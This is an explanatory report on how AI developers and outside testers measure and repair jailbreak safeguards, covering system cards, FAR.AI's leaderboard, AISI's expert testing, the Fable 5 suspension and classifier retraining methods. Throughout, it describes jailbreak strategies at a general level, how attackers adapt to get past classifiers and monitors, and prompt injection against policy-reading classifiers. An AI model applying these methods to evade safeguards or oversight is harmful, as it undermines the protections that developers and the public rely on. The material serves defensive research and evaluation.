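OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports targeted red-teaming on biology before the model's release in April. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models released in July, all treated as High capability in biology. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI improved its safeguards against universal jailbreaks found through automated red-teaming. It also added activation classifiers to detect misuse for hacking, which read the guarded model's internal activations as Anthropic's linear probes do.

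OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a more elaborate version of the two-tier monitor. The first tier combines activation classifiers with an updated topic classifier, and anything that either flags goes to the second tier, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. In higher-risk uses, an activation classifier can also pause an answer while another check determines whether it is harmful. If the check finds no harm, the answer continues, so a false alarm only delays it briefly.

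OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning monitor performs about as well as GPT-5.5's. The model's own refusals improved more. Without any monitors, Astra resisted 97.3% of jailbreak prompts on high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. The gap exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI's attack models had written the prompts to beat earlier models.

Half of these prompts came from an attack model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra's resistance extended beyond one attacker's methods. Astra also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attack models that adapted over several turns. Anthropic's early attempts to train a model on successful attacks generalised poorly, but OpenAI's results suggest this approach can now work better.

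OpenAI tested the full system by replaying old jailbreaks and found "no material regressions". Automated searches then found new jailbreaks that got the system to help write software exploits. One part of this automated work used about 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI added fixes and was still testing them when it published the system card.

Four private organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards and were told which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The card does not report how long they spent or how many lesser problems they found, and most of the detail concerns hacking rather than biology. Its section on jailbreak testing mentions no government institute or bounty results.

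Not all of OpenAI's other models get the newest safeguards. OpenAI reused the July system for updated GPT-5.6 models in August, and again for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models it released after Astra.

### Whether the safeguards improved

The number of serious findings by outside experts fell from 16 for ChatGPT agent to three for GPT-5 and none for Astra, but OpenAI used a different standard each time. For ChatGPT agent, a report had to exceed a threshold on a rubric to count. For GPT-5, OpenAI had to judge the information practically useful for making a weapon. For Astra, a jailbreak had to unlock content that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then rated its severity partly by how much it weakened the model. The attackers and the time they spent also changed, so the decline is weak evidence that the safeguards improved.

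None of the three cards reports how often the biology monitors wrongly block ordinary traffic. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous content, and that its policy errs on the side of caution. Astra has a stricter refusal setting for higher-risk situations, while vetted research organisations can apply for access to some answers unavailable to other users. A single false-positive rate would therefore hide large differences between users.

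The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. When SecureBio later tested Astra with its safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of high-risk prompts and answered 95.3% of safe ones, which means it refused safe prompts at nearly five times Sol's rate.

A simple calculation can help to distinguish better judgement from greater strictness. Suppose each system gives every prompt a danger score, and that the scores for harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is

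*d* = *z*(share of harmful prompts refused) + *z*(share of harmless prompts answered),

where *z* converts a share to its position on a standard bell curve. Changing the threshold leaves *d* the same, while a system that is better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart has a higher *d*. The table also applies the formula to OpenAI's own tests of the models without monitors, counting any safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal.

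| Test | Harmful prompts refused, Sol to Astra | Harmless prompts answered, Sol to Astra | *d*, Sol to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, with safeguards | 66.2% to 82.9% | 99% to 95.3% | 2.7 to 2.6 |
| OpenAI, model only, severe | 94.3% to 99.8% | 98.9% to 97.8% | 3.9 to 4.9 |
| OpenAI, model only, dual-use | 91.1% to 97.0% | 98.9% to 97.8% | 3.6 to 3.9 |

In SecureBio's test, Astra's results are about what we would expect from Sol at a stricter threshold. In OpenAI's tests, Astra seems better than Sol at recognising the most dangerous requests, with a smaller gain on dual-use ones. The results may differ because Astra's model improved while its monitors added false alarms, or because SecureBio's prompts were harder to classify. The bell curves are an approximation, and small changes in a share close to 100% have a large effect on *d*.

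## What outside testers found in deployed and published safeguards

Most of the results so far come from the companies that built the safeguards, and each company chose its own attackers, questions and definition of success. Outside testers can run the same test on several companies' models. FAR.AI, which had attacked ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 before their release, did this in July 2026 and found very large differences between models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published figures on how long its experts take to break a safeguard. FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks, while AISI's experts could change their approach when an attack failed, and the two methods sometimes gave very different impressions of the same model.

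### Why attackers need to adapt

A fixed set of attacks is cheap to run and treats every model alike, but it tends to make safeguards look stronger than they are. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of the attacks in a test set. If each new attempt by a real attacker has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent. Someone who keeps repeating a failed idea will do worse than the formula predicts, and someone who works out why an attempt failed can do much better.

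Developers can also patch the particular prompts that circulate online. In FAR.AI's test, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected word-for-word copies of public attacks to work poorly for this reason, so they wrote a new version of each attack using the same general technique.

Meta's first Prompt Guard had good test scores, but outsiders defeated it with a formatting change. If the whole AI system has open weights, an attacker may not need to fool the guard model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) points out that people who run such a system themselves can switch off any extra monitoring models.

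Keeping a classifier on a company's own servers prevents that, but attackers can still adapt. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. FAR.AI's leaderboard left out automated attacks that learn from a model's responses because they cost too much to run at scale.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI launched the leaderboard on 29 July 2026 with results for four flagship models. The team had collected 67 techniques, such as role-play, appeals to authority and ways of disguising text, mostly by adapting ideas from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Combining the techniques gives more than 100 million possible attacks.

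A program assembled 1,000 of these combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer assembled another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work, without tailoring them to any one model. The team tried all 1,500 on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

Running every attack on all 360 requests would have required too many resources, so the team tested in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team ran the remaining attacks on the domain's full set of 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of that set, or 54 requests. Anthropic's bounties used a stricter definition, under which a universal jailbreak had to get every question answered.

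| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the red-teamer's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, as were nearly half of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of them worked in three or more domains, whereas successful random attacks more often worked in only one.

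All four models refused almost all of the chemistry and explosives requests when the team asked plainly, so a test without jailbreaks would have made them look about equally safe in those domains.

The red-teamer's attacks were much more effective than the random ones, but both exposed the same weaknesses. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. So a developer could use random search, which takes few resources, to find out which domains need work, but it would greatly underestimate how often a red-teamer's attacks succeed.

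FAR.AI also tested the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in either. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at both companies. This is plausible, but the test treated each model and its safeguards as a single system, so it cannot separate the effect of the classifiers from that of refusal training.

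#### What the prices mean

The $58 and $278 figures are FAR.AI's spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that it spent about $3,650 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten near-copies of the same attack are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tries each attack on a few requests and fully tests only the promising ones:

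expected cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × (*V* / *W*) × *R*.

Here *c* is the price of one query, *K*₁ is the number of requests in the quick check (8), and *K* is the number needed to be reasonably sure that an attack is universal (103). *s* is the share of attacks that pass the quick check, *V* is the number of attacks available, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. *R* raises the cost if the successful attacks are near-copies.

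As an invented example, suppose a query costs 5 cents and 10% of attacks pass the quick check. Testing an attack then takes 17.5 queries on average. If one attack in 20 passes both tests and *R* is 2, the expected cost is

$0.05 × 17.5 × 20 × 2 = $35.

Calculated this way, the cost for Grok 4.5 ranged from $102 in chemistry to $206 in hacking, excluding biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranged from $307 to $581, also excluding biology. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only $24 for Grok's weakest domain, hacking, probably because it uses the simpler average. The post also claims that a $58 attack worked on Grok in every domain, which conflicts with the paper's result for biology.

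If no attack succeeds, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then sets *W* to about 3, because if the expected number of successes were 3, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The resulting $14,200 figure is a lower limit on the average cost. It depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, and would have roughly doubled if the team had tried twice as many attacks without success. The paper gives the same figure for every combination of model and domain in which no attack succeeded, including Grok in biology, so matching figures do not show that two models are equally secure.

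FAR.AI's headline claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold is based on comparing $58 from the first method with $14,200 from the second. With the second method alone, the median cost across domains was $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. The other two models therefore cost at least 87 times as much to break as Grok and at least 36 times as much as Gemini. The ranking stayed the same when the team changed the method's assumptions.

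These prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend.

#### What a result of zero leaves open

If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Among 100 million possible attacks, that rate would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks. An attacker who adapts might find one without much random searching.

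FAR.AI used three automated graders, which checked whether an answer was helpful, was relevant, and contained enough items from a rubric. The team compared the graders' combined verdict with human labels on 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless answers as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

The graders missed 33% of real successes in biology. If they missed the same share for every attack, an attack that truly succeeded on all 72 biology requests would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The share must vary, because ten attacks met that threshold in biology on an older version of Grok. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it appears.

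Missed successes are unlikely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. When people checked 100 random answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no real successes.

A larger gap is that the test did not measure false positives, because all 360 requests were harmful. Claude Fable 5 hands most biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model, and some of its advantage may come from that strictness. FAR.AI also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the number of jailbreaks does not measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

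The comparison still matters for anyone relying on a single company's safeguards, because a person refused by Claude or GPT can take the same request to Grok or Gemini. The protection from stricter safeguards therefore depends partly on how much less useful the models with weaker safeguards are.

### One update seen from outside

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. The red-teamer found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

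The change in biology is unlikely to be chance. If both versions had been equally vulnerable, the probability that all ten counted attacks would be on the older one is about one in a thousand, or somewhat higher because the attacks shared many techniques and so were not fully independent. But the improvement may be smaller than a drop from ten to zero suggests. An attack that succeeded on 55 of 72 biology requests before the update and 53 afterwards would be counted before the update but not after it.

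The paper does not identify what xAI changed. The company may have added a biology classifier, trained the model to refuse more biology requests, or both. A biology-only classifier would fit the pattern well, since it would not block requests about explosives or hacking. Because the underlying model changed too, the test cannot show whether retraining a safeguard caused the improvement.

*Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026), from F5, which sells security products, also ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. A later version of the ranking, in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third. That may reflect better safeguards at xAI, but F5 uses its own attacks and scoring, so its rankings can't confirm that the weaknesses FAR.AI found are gone.

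### How long experts need

AISI measures a safeguard by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its trends report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological weapons. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Each jailbreak got its system to comply with most of the requests.

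This figure comes from only two tests. AISI does not name the systems or say whether the same company made them, so the increase may not show one developer's progress. The experts used a jailbreak that was already public on the first system but had to invent one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore excludes the time someone else spent finding the first jailbreak, although a well-maintained safeguard would have blocked it once it was public.

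By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This is evidence against the idea that jailbreaks are harmless because they make a model's answers worse.

AISI also found that progress was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, the speaker says it took about 30 minutes to break some companies' latest models and about five hours to break others'. The same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology, as FAR.AI later found with Grok 4.5 and Gemini.

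More capable models did not necessarily have stronger safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition to attack AI agents. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. If so, a company cannot expect its next model to be safer without further work on the safeguards.

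#### The same models under both kinds of test

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much the testing method can matter. AISI took six hours to develop a universal hacking jailbreak for the model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. FAR.AI later tried 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in hacking or any other domain.

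OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI's discovery, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. A configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The tests also differed in scope, since FAR.AI used ordinary chat messages and did not run the models as agents. But the simplest explanation for much of the difference is that AISI's experts could learn from their failures.

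According to a blog post by Penligent, a security company, the GPT-5.6 system card describes how AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in that model. AISI found them in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced these attacks and applied fixes, though AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI then found no such jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version.

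OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that the company had itself run more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single graphics processor. The company also promised to continue the search after release and to retest each jailbreak that it fixed. AISI still succeeded in every round, so each set of fixes evidently left other vulnerabilities.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

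A report from outside testers contributed to Claude Fable 5 going offline in June 2026. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

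DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) describes the order as an export control directive from the Department of Commerce. Anthropic said at the time that the order did not explain the security concern in detail (quoted in Willison, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

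Anthropic disputed how serious this was. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It described the work as routine defensive security that Fable 5 blocked only as a precaution. The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attack can get past them without reaching anything very dangerous. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

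Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier. Anthropic presents the classifier as part of its response to the order, but its account does not establish that the government made it a condition.

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic gives no figure for variations on it. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

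The repair also had a drawback, as retraining did in Anthropic's May 2025 test. Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase.

The order lasted eighteen days, longer than the one to ten days Anthropic had expected many jailbreak fixes to take. But that period included a joint review of the evidence, and the company has not said when the classifier was ready.

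As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It opened a new programme on HackerOne for researchers to report possible hacking jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later, so its result of zero applies to the retrained safeguards and does not show whether the classifiers that Anthropic launched on 9 June would have done as well.

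## Rewriting the rules, adding attack examples or changing the design

A safeguard classifier can fail because its rules leave something out, because an attack disguises a topic the rules already cover, or because the classifier isn't given the evidence it needs. New rules suit the first fault, attack examples the second, and a new design the third. Each fix does little for the other two faults.

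### A spoiler filter with three holes

Suppose a library runs a chatbot that discusses mystery novels without giving away the endings. Its written rules forbid revealing a novel's culprit and permit discussion of plot, setting and style. One classifier reads each question, and another reads only the chatbot's answer. The library trained both on examples generated from the rules.

Three readers get past the classifiers. One asks who did it in a novel's television adaptation, which the rules don't cover. Another asks about the novel itself, but in verse. The third gives each suspect a number and asks which number to watch in the final chapter. That question could be an innocent one about the plot, and the chatbot's answer, "Four", means nothing on its own.

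| Bypass | New rule | Attack examples | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television version | Fixes it | Block similar questions, but contradict the written rules | No effect |
| Question in verse | Little effect, since the rules already forbid the answer | Fix it, if the library adds harmless verse too | Little effect |
| Numbered suspects | Could ban numbered lists, including harmless ones | Teach the answer classifier to block the word "four" | Fixes it, if the new classifier can connect question and answer |

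For the numbered suspects, the library needs one classifier that reads the question and answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Banning numbered lists would be a cruder fix. Attackers got around a similar ban on codes in Anthropic's 2025 input classifier.

Real attacks can exploit several faults at once. If a reader numbers the suspects in verse, the library may need both attack examples and a new design.

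### Changing the rules

Editing a constitution has no effect until the developer regenerates the training data, retrains the classifier and resets its threshold. The regenerated data will cover the new topic in every disguise the developer already knows about. For example, if the library's software already rewrites its examples in French, it will also write French questions about television endings.

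The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one. Training on examples generated from it improved the robustness of Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers by more than 40%. The versions with and without those examples used the same pool of ordinary harmless text, so the comparison measures what the list adds beyond that text.

The team then divided the permitted topics into three groups: harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, which other safeguards handle. It removed one group at a time and retrained. Removing any group made both classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single group mattered most to both. A list of permitted topics should therefore include more than the topics closest to the forbidden ones.

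A rule change can also reduce false positives, as it did in preliminary experiments when the team found subjects that an earlier classifier blocked too often, added them to the permitted list and retrained. The library could do the same if its new rule started blocking questions about who plays the detective on television.

Sharma and colleagues recommend checking every retrained classifier for new weaknesses to particular kinds of jailbreak, because a new version can look better overall and still be worse against one of them.

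### Classifiers that read their rules at run time

Developers can skip retraining if the classifier reads its rules each time it judges a message. Llama Guard did a simple version of this with its list of harm categories. OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models take a full written policy and reason about it before giving a label. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that this lets teams revise a policy quickly, and Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* puts the time at hours instead of weeks.

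OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, a similar internal OpenAI model, and with general-purpose models given the same task. In the first test, each model judged each text under several policies at once and got credit for a text only if every label was right. The other two columns give F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot.

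| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column understate how often the models judge a single policy correctly. If a model judged five policies independently and got each one right 86% of the time, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. Training the gpt-oss models to follow policies raised their scores by 11 to 14 percentage points on this test and by much less on the other two.

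None of these models is a conventional classifier trained on labelled examples for one policy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, but gives no figures for the difference. It suggests training one for more complex risks.

Anthropic's results with prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also support this. When Sharma and colleagues gave Sonnet more examples that it had got wrong without help, its judgments generally improved but remained worse than those of Anthropic's trained classifiers. Each extra example also lengthened the text Sonnet had to process for every message.

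OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train on, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than a fast answer. The compute required is a serious limit. According to Maginative, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total compute to safety reasoning in some recent launches.

To save time and compute, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what goes to Safety Reasoner, the model that reads the policy. GPT-6 Astra's two-tier monitor works in much the same way. If the smaller classifiers miss an attack, rewriting the policy cannot fix the problem, because the attack never reaches Safety Reasoner.

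A classifier that follows written instructions may also follow instructions planted in the text it is judging. In one test, OpenAI measured how often its gpt-oss-safeguard models resisted user messages designed to make them break a rule set by the system. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the model it was built from, and the smaller one resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the results are only weak evidence of how they would behave as classifiers.

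### Rapid Response

When an attack disguises a familiar topic in a new way, a developer needs examples of the disguise but may have seen only one or two. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested in *Rapid Response* whether so few examples could be enough. Their method, jailbreak proliferation, uses a language model to summarise how an observed attack works and then write similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. Anthropic later used the technique in its May 2025 retraining test.

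The team used six automated attack strategies against three chatbots, each guarded by Llama Guard 2. For each strategy, the defender saw a few successful attacks and generated 1,000 variations. The team then tested the repaired system on new attacks using the same strategies and on variants the defender had not seen, such as the same approach with a different encoding. The training and test sets had no harmful requests in common.

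Retraining Llama Guard worked best of the five repairs the team compared. With one observed example per strategy, it cut attacks' original success rate by 99.6% for strategies the defender had seen and by 93.6% for unseen variants.

In another repair, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the attacks. This also worked well on familiar strategies, cutting attack success more than fifteenfold after one example, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants. A text pattern can capture only an attack's wording, which an attacker can easily change.

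When the team retrained Llama Guard only on copies of the observed attacks, the average attack success rate across both test sets was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variations. The training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the attacks. Using a more capable model to write the variations helped less, and not consistently.

#### The effect on harmless messages

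The team trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, and set the new threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. On other messages from WildChat, refusals rose only slightly. Stricter blocking alone therefore can't explain the large fall in attack success.

But the harmless training messages also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained guard may have done well partly because it had learned what WildChat messages look like. WildChat had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so it probably contained few of the borderline questions that a stricter guard would block by mistake. In a later test, Anthropic did find more false positives on advanced biology questions.

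Some of the generated attacks were not harmful. In one case, the model was supposed to ask for something dangerous but instead asked how to make a device that would warn a community of an emergency. If a developer labels that message as an attack, the classifier learns to block a reasonable question. Checking each generated attack against an unguarded model, as Sharma and colleagues did for their automated attacks, would catch many of these mistakes.

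#### What the test assumed

Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. In practice, an attacker may use one for weeks before anyone notices. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks to exploit it. The benchmark used variants fixed in advance to represent attackers who adapt, but did not test any such attackers. Like Clymer and colleagues, Peng and colleagues doubt that quick repairs are enough if a single answer could cause serious harm.

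### Finding the attack as well as learning from it

Later projects tried to automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) started from a test in which Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but 50%, 20% and 12% of the same prompts when they were put into three unfamiliar forms.

Their own guard, built on the small GPT-2 model, looks for messages unlike those it trained on. It represents each message as a list of numbers, *f(x)*, and measures its distance from the average safe message and the average unsafe one:

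*d*_c*(x)* = √[(*f(x)* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f(x)* − μ_c)].

Here μ_c is the average for class *c*, and Σ records how the numbers usually vary together, so unusual differences count for more. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the guard treats the message as unfamiliar and updates a small share of its parameters.

The guard detected 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks in the test, and 96.8% of the messages it flagged as unfamiliar were jailbreaks. It typically reached its best performance on a new attack after two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. It also kept an F1 of about 85% on familiar prompts. But its training had included jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text, which may have made new ones easier to detect.

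This method depends on the attack looking strange, but a harmful request about a topic the rules don't cover may look ordinary, like the library reader's question about the television version.

#### Different data for new forms and new topics

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles both cases. Since April 2026, it has updated the guardrail sold by Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Staff confirm each new threat and supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, roughly half of them harmless.

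For a new disguise, the system works out rules for rewriting text in that form, then applies them to stored requests covering ten kinds of harm and to harmless requests. Most of the harmless requests are ordinary, but between 20% and 30% are close to the boundary with harmful ones. Including harmless requests teaches the guardrail not to block a message because of its form alone.

Without such examples, the library could easily make its chatbot worse. Suppose the chatbot receives 200 questions in verse a day, and five of them ask for an ending. If every verse question in the training data is an attack, the classifier may learn to block all verse. It would then stop the five attacks but also block 195 harmless questions. OpenAI's 2022 moderation model learned a similar shortcut from the phrase "all immigrants".

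For a new topic, all the harmless samples in the Sangfor system concern that topic. For example, to teach the guardrail to block help with gambling, the system also writes requests for material that discourages gambling. If the harmless samples were unrelated to gambling, the guardrail could learn to block the whole subject.

The system also searches ordinary traffic for topics that nobody has reported. It scores each conversation by its average distance in meaning from the ten most similar training samples:

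*s(x)* = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ*(x)*, φ*(x′)*)),

where φ turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the sum runs over the ten nearest samples *x′*. If at least 30 unusual conversations form a cluster, staff decide whether they represent a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people discuss, or noise. This should work for topics that many people raise, but a lone attacker would probably never form a large enough cluster.

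Ming and colleagues report that the system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. These are the developers' own figures, and they don't measure how long each repair held up against attackers.

#### Looking up old attacks

Another approach is to give the classifier a searchable store of known attacks without changing its parameters. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that looks for newly published jailbreak collections at a set interval, such as weekly or monthly, and adds them to its store automatically. The system uses popularity as a rough guide to quality.

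Adding an attack to a store is quicker than retraining. But Ming and colleagues object that such systems can store an attack only after someone has encountered it, and that they cope poorly with variants. A store filled from public collections will also miss any jailbreak that its inventor keeps private.

### Retraining the chatbot itself

A developer can also use attack examples to train the guarded model to refuse. This did not generalise reliably in Anthropic's early experiments, but it seems to have worked better for GPT-6 Astra. Yang and colleagues point out that such fine-tuning also takes a lot of resources and can make a model less creative.

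### When speed is not enough

Adding attack examples is the quickest way to repair a trained classifier. For a model that reads a written policy, changing a rule can be even quicker. Changing the design takes much longer, weeks to months by Anthropic's estimate.

A quick repair can be a poor choice if the classifier's input doesn't contain the evidence it needs. The library could collect a thousand answers like "Four" and "Seven" and retrain its answer classifier overnight. The classifier would then block some spoilers, but it would also block harmless answers about how many books are in a series. Lowering its threshold would block more of both.

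A change of design can also make the system better for harmless users, because context can show that an alarming answer is innocent as well as help catch harmful answers that look innocent. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of production traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038% when Anthropic replaced its separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. The two systems guarded different Claude models, so some of the fall may reflect different traffic.

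Developers can add attack examples as a temporary fix while they build the new design. The library could spend a day training its question classifier on numbered lists of suspects, with harmless numbered lists for balance, and accept some false alarms for a few weeks. Once the new classifier was ready, the library could drop those examples and check whether the false alarms went away.

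## How a successful jailbreak is defined, graded and priced

Developers have to decide whether an attack succeeded before they can fix the weakness it exposed. In chemistry or biology, an answer can be vague, half right, or correct except for the critical step. Developers therefore need one rule for judging a single answer and another for judging the attack that produced it. Changing either rule can change the number of jailbreaks they report, even if the classifier stays the same.

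### Scoring one answer

Anthropic compares the answer an attacker obtains with what a model without safeguards would have written. As a harmless example, suppose a chatbot must not explain how to mend a bicycle puncture, and an attacker gets it to answer.

The tester first asks an unguarded model the question that the attacker is trying to get answered. A language model turns the unguarded model's answers into a list of key items, with several acceptable wordings for each. For example, "tyre levers" and "spoon handles" might both earn the point for getting the tyre off. The tester scores an unguarded answer against the list to get a reference score, then scores the attacker's answer in the same way. The attacker passes with at least half the reference score.

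| Item on the list | Unguarded answer | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the wheel off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lever the tyre off the rim | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Find the hole, with water or by ear | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Roughen the rubber around it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Glue on a patch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Check the tyre for glass or thorns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the tube and tyre back | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inflate to the pressure printed on the tyre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
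| Total | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The unguarded answer scores 6, so the pass mark is 3. Answer B covers the repair but fails, while Answer A passes even though anyone who followed it would put the punctured tube back into the tyre. This can happen because every item earns the same number of points, as in Sharma and colleagues' sample rubric. The answer in their sample is in French and still earns 6 points out of 12, so translation alone does not prevent the grader from awarding points.

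If the tester required the full reference score, Answer A would fail too. Anthropic's private bounty shows how much the pass mark can matter. The table applies different rules to the 85 reports the team kept.

| Detail required, compared with an unguarded model | Reports answering more than six questions | Reports answering all ten |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 9 | 0 |
| Full | 0 | 0 |

At full detail, no participant answered more than six of the ten questions. Anthropic's conclusion that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore holds under three of the four rules, but under the fourth there would have been nine universal jailbreaks.

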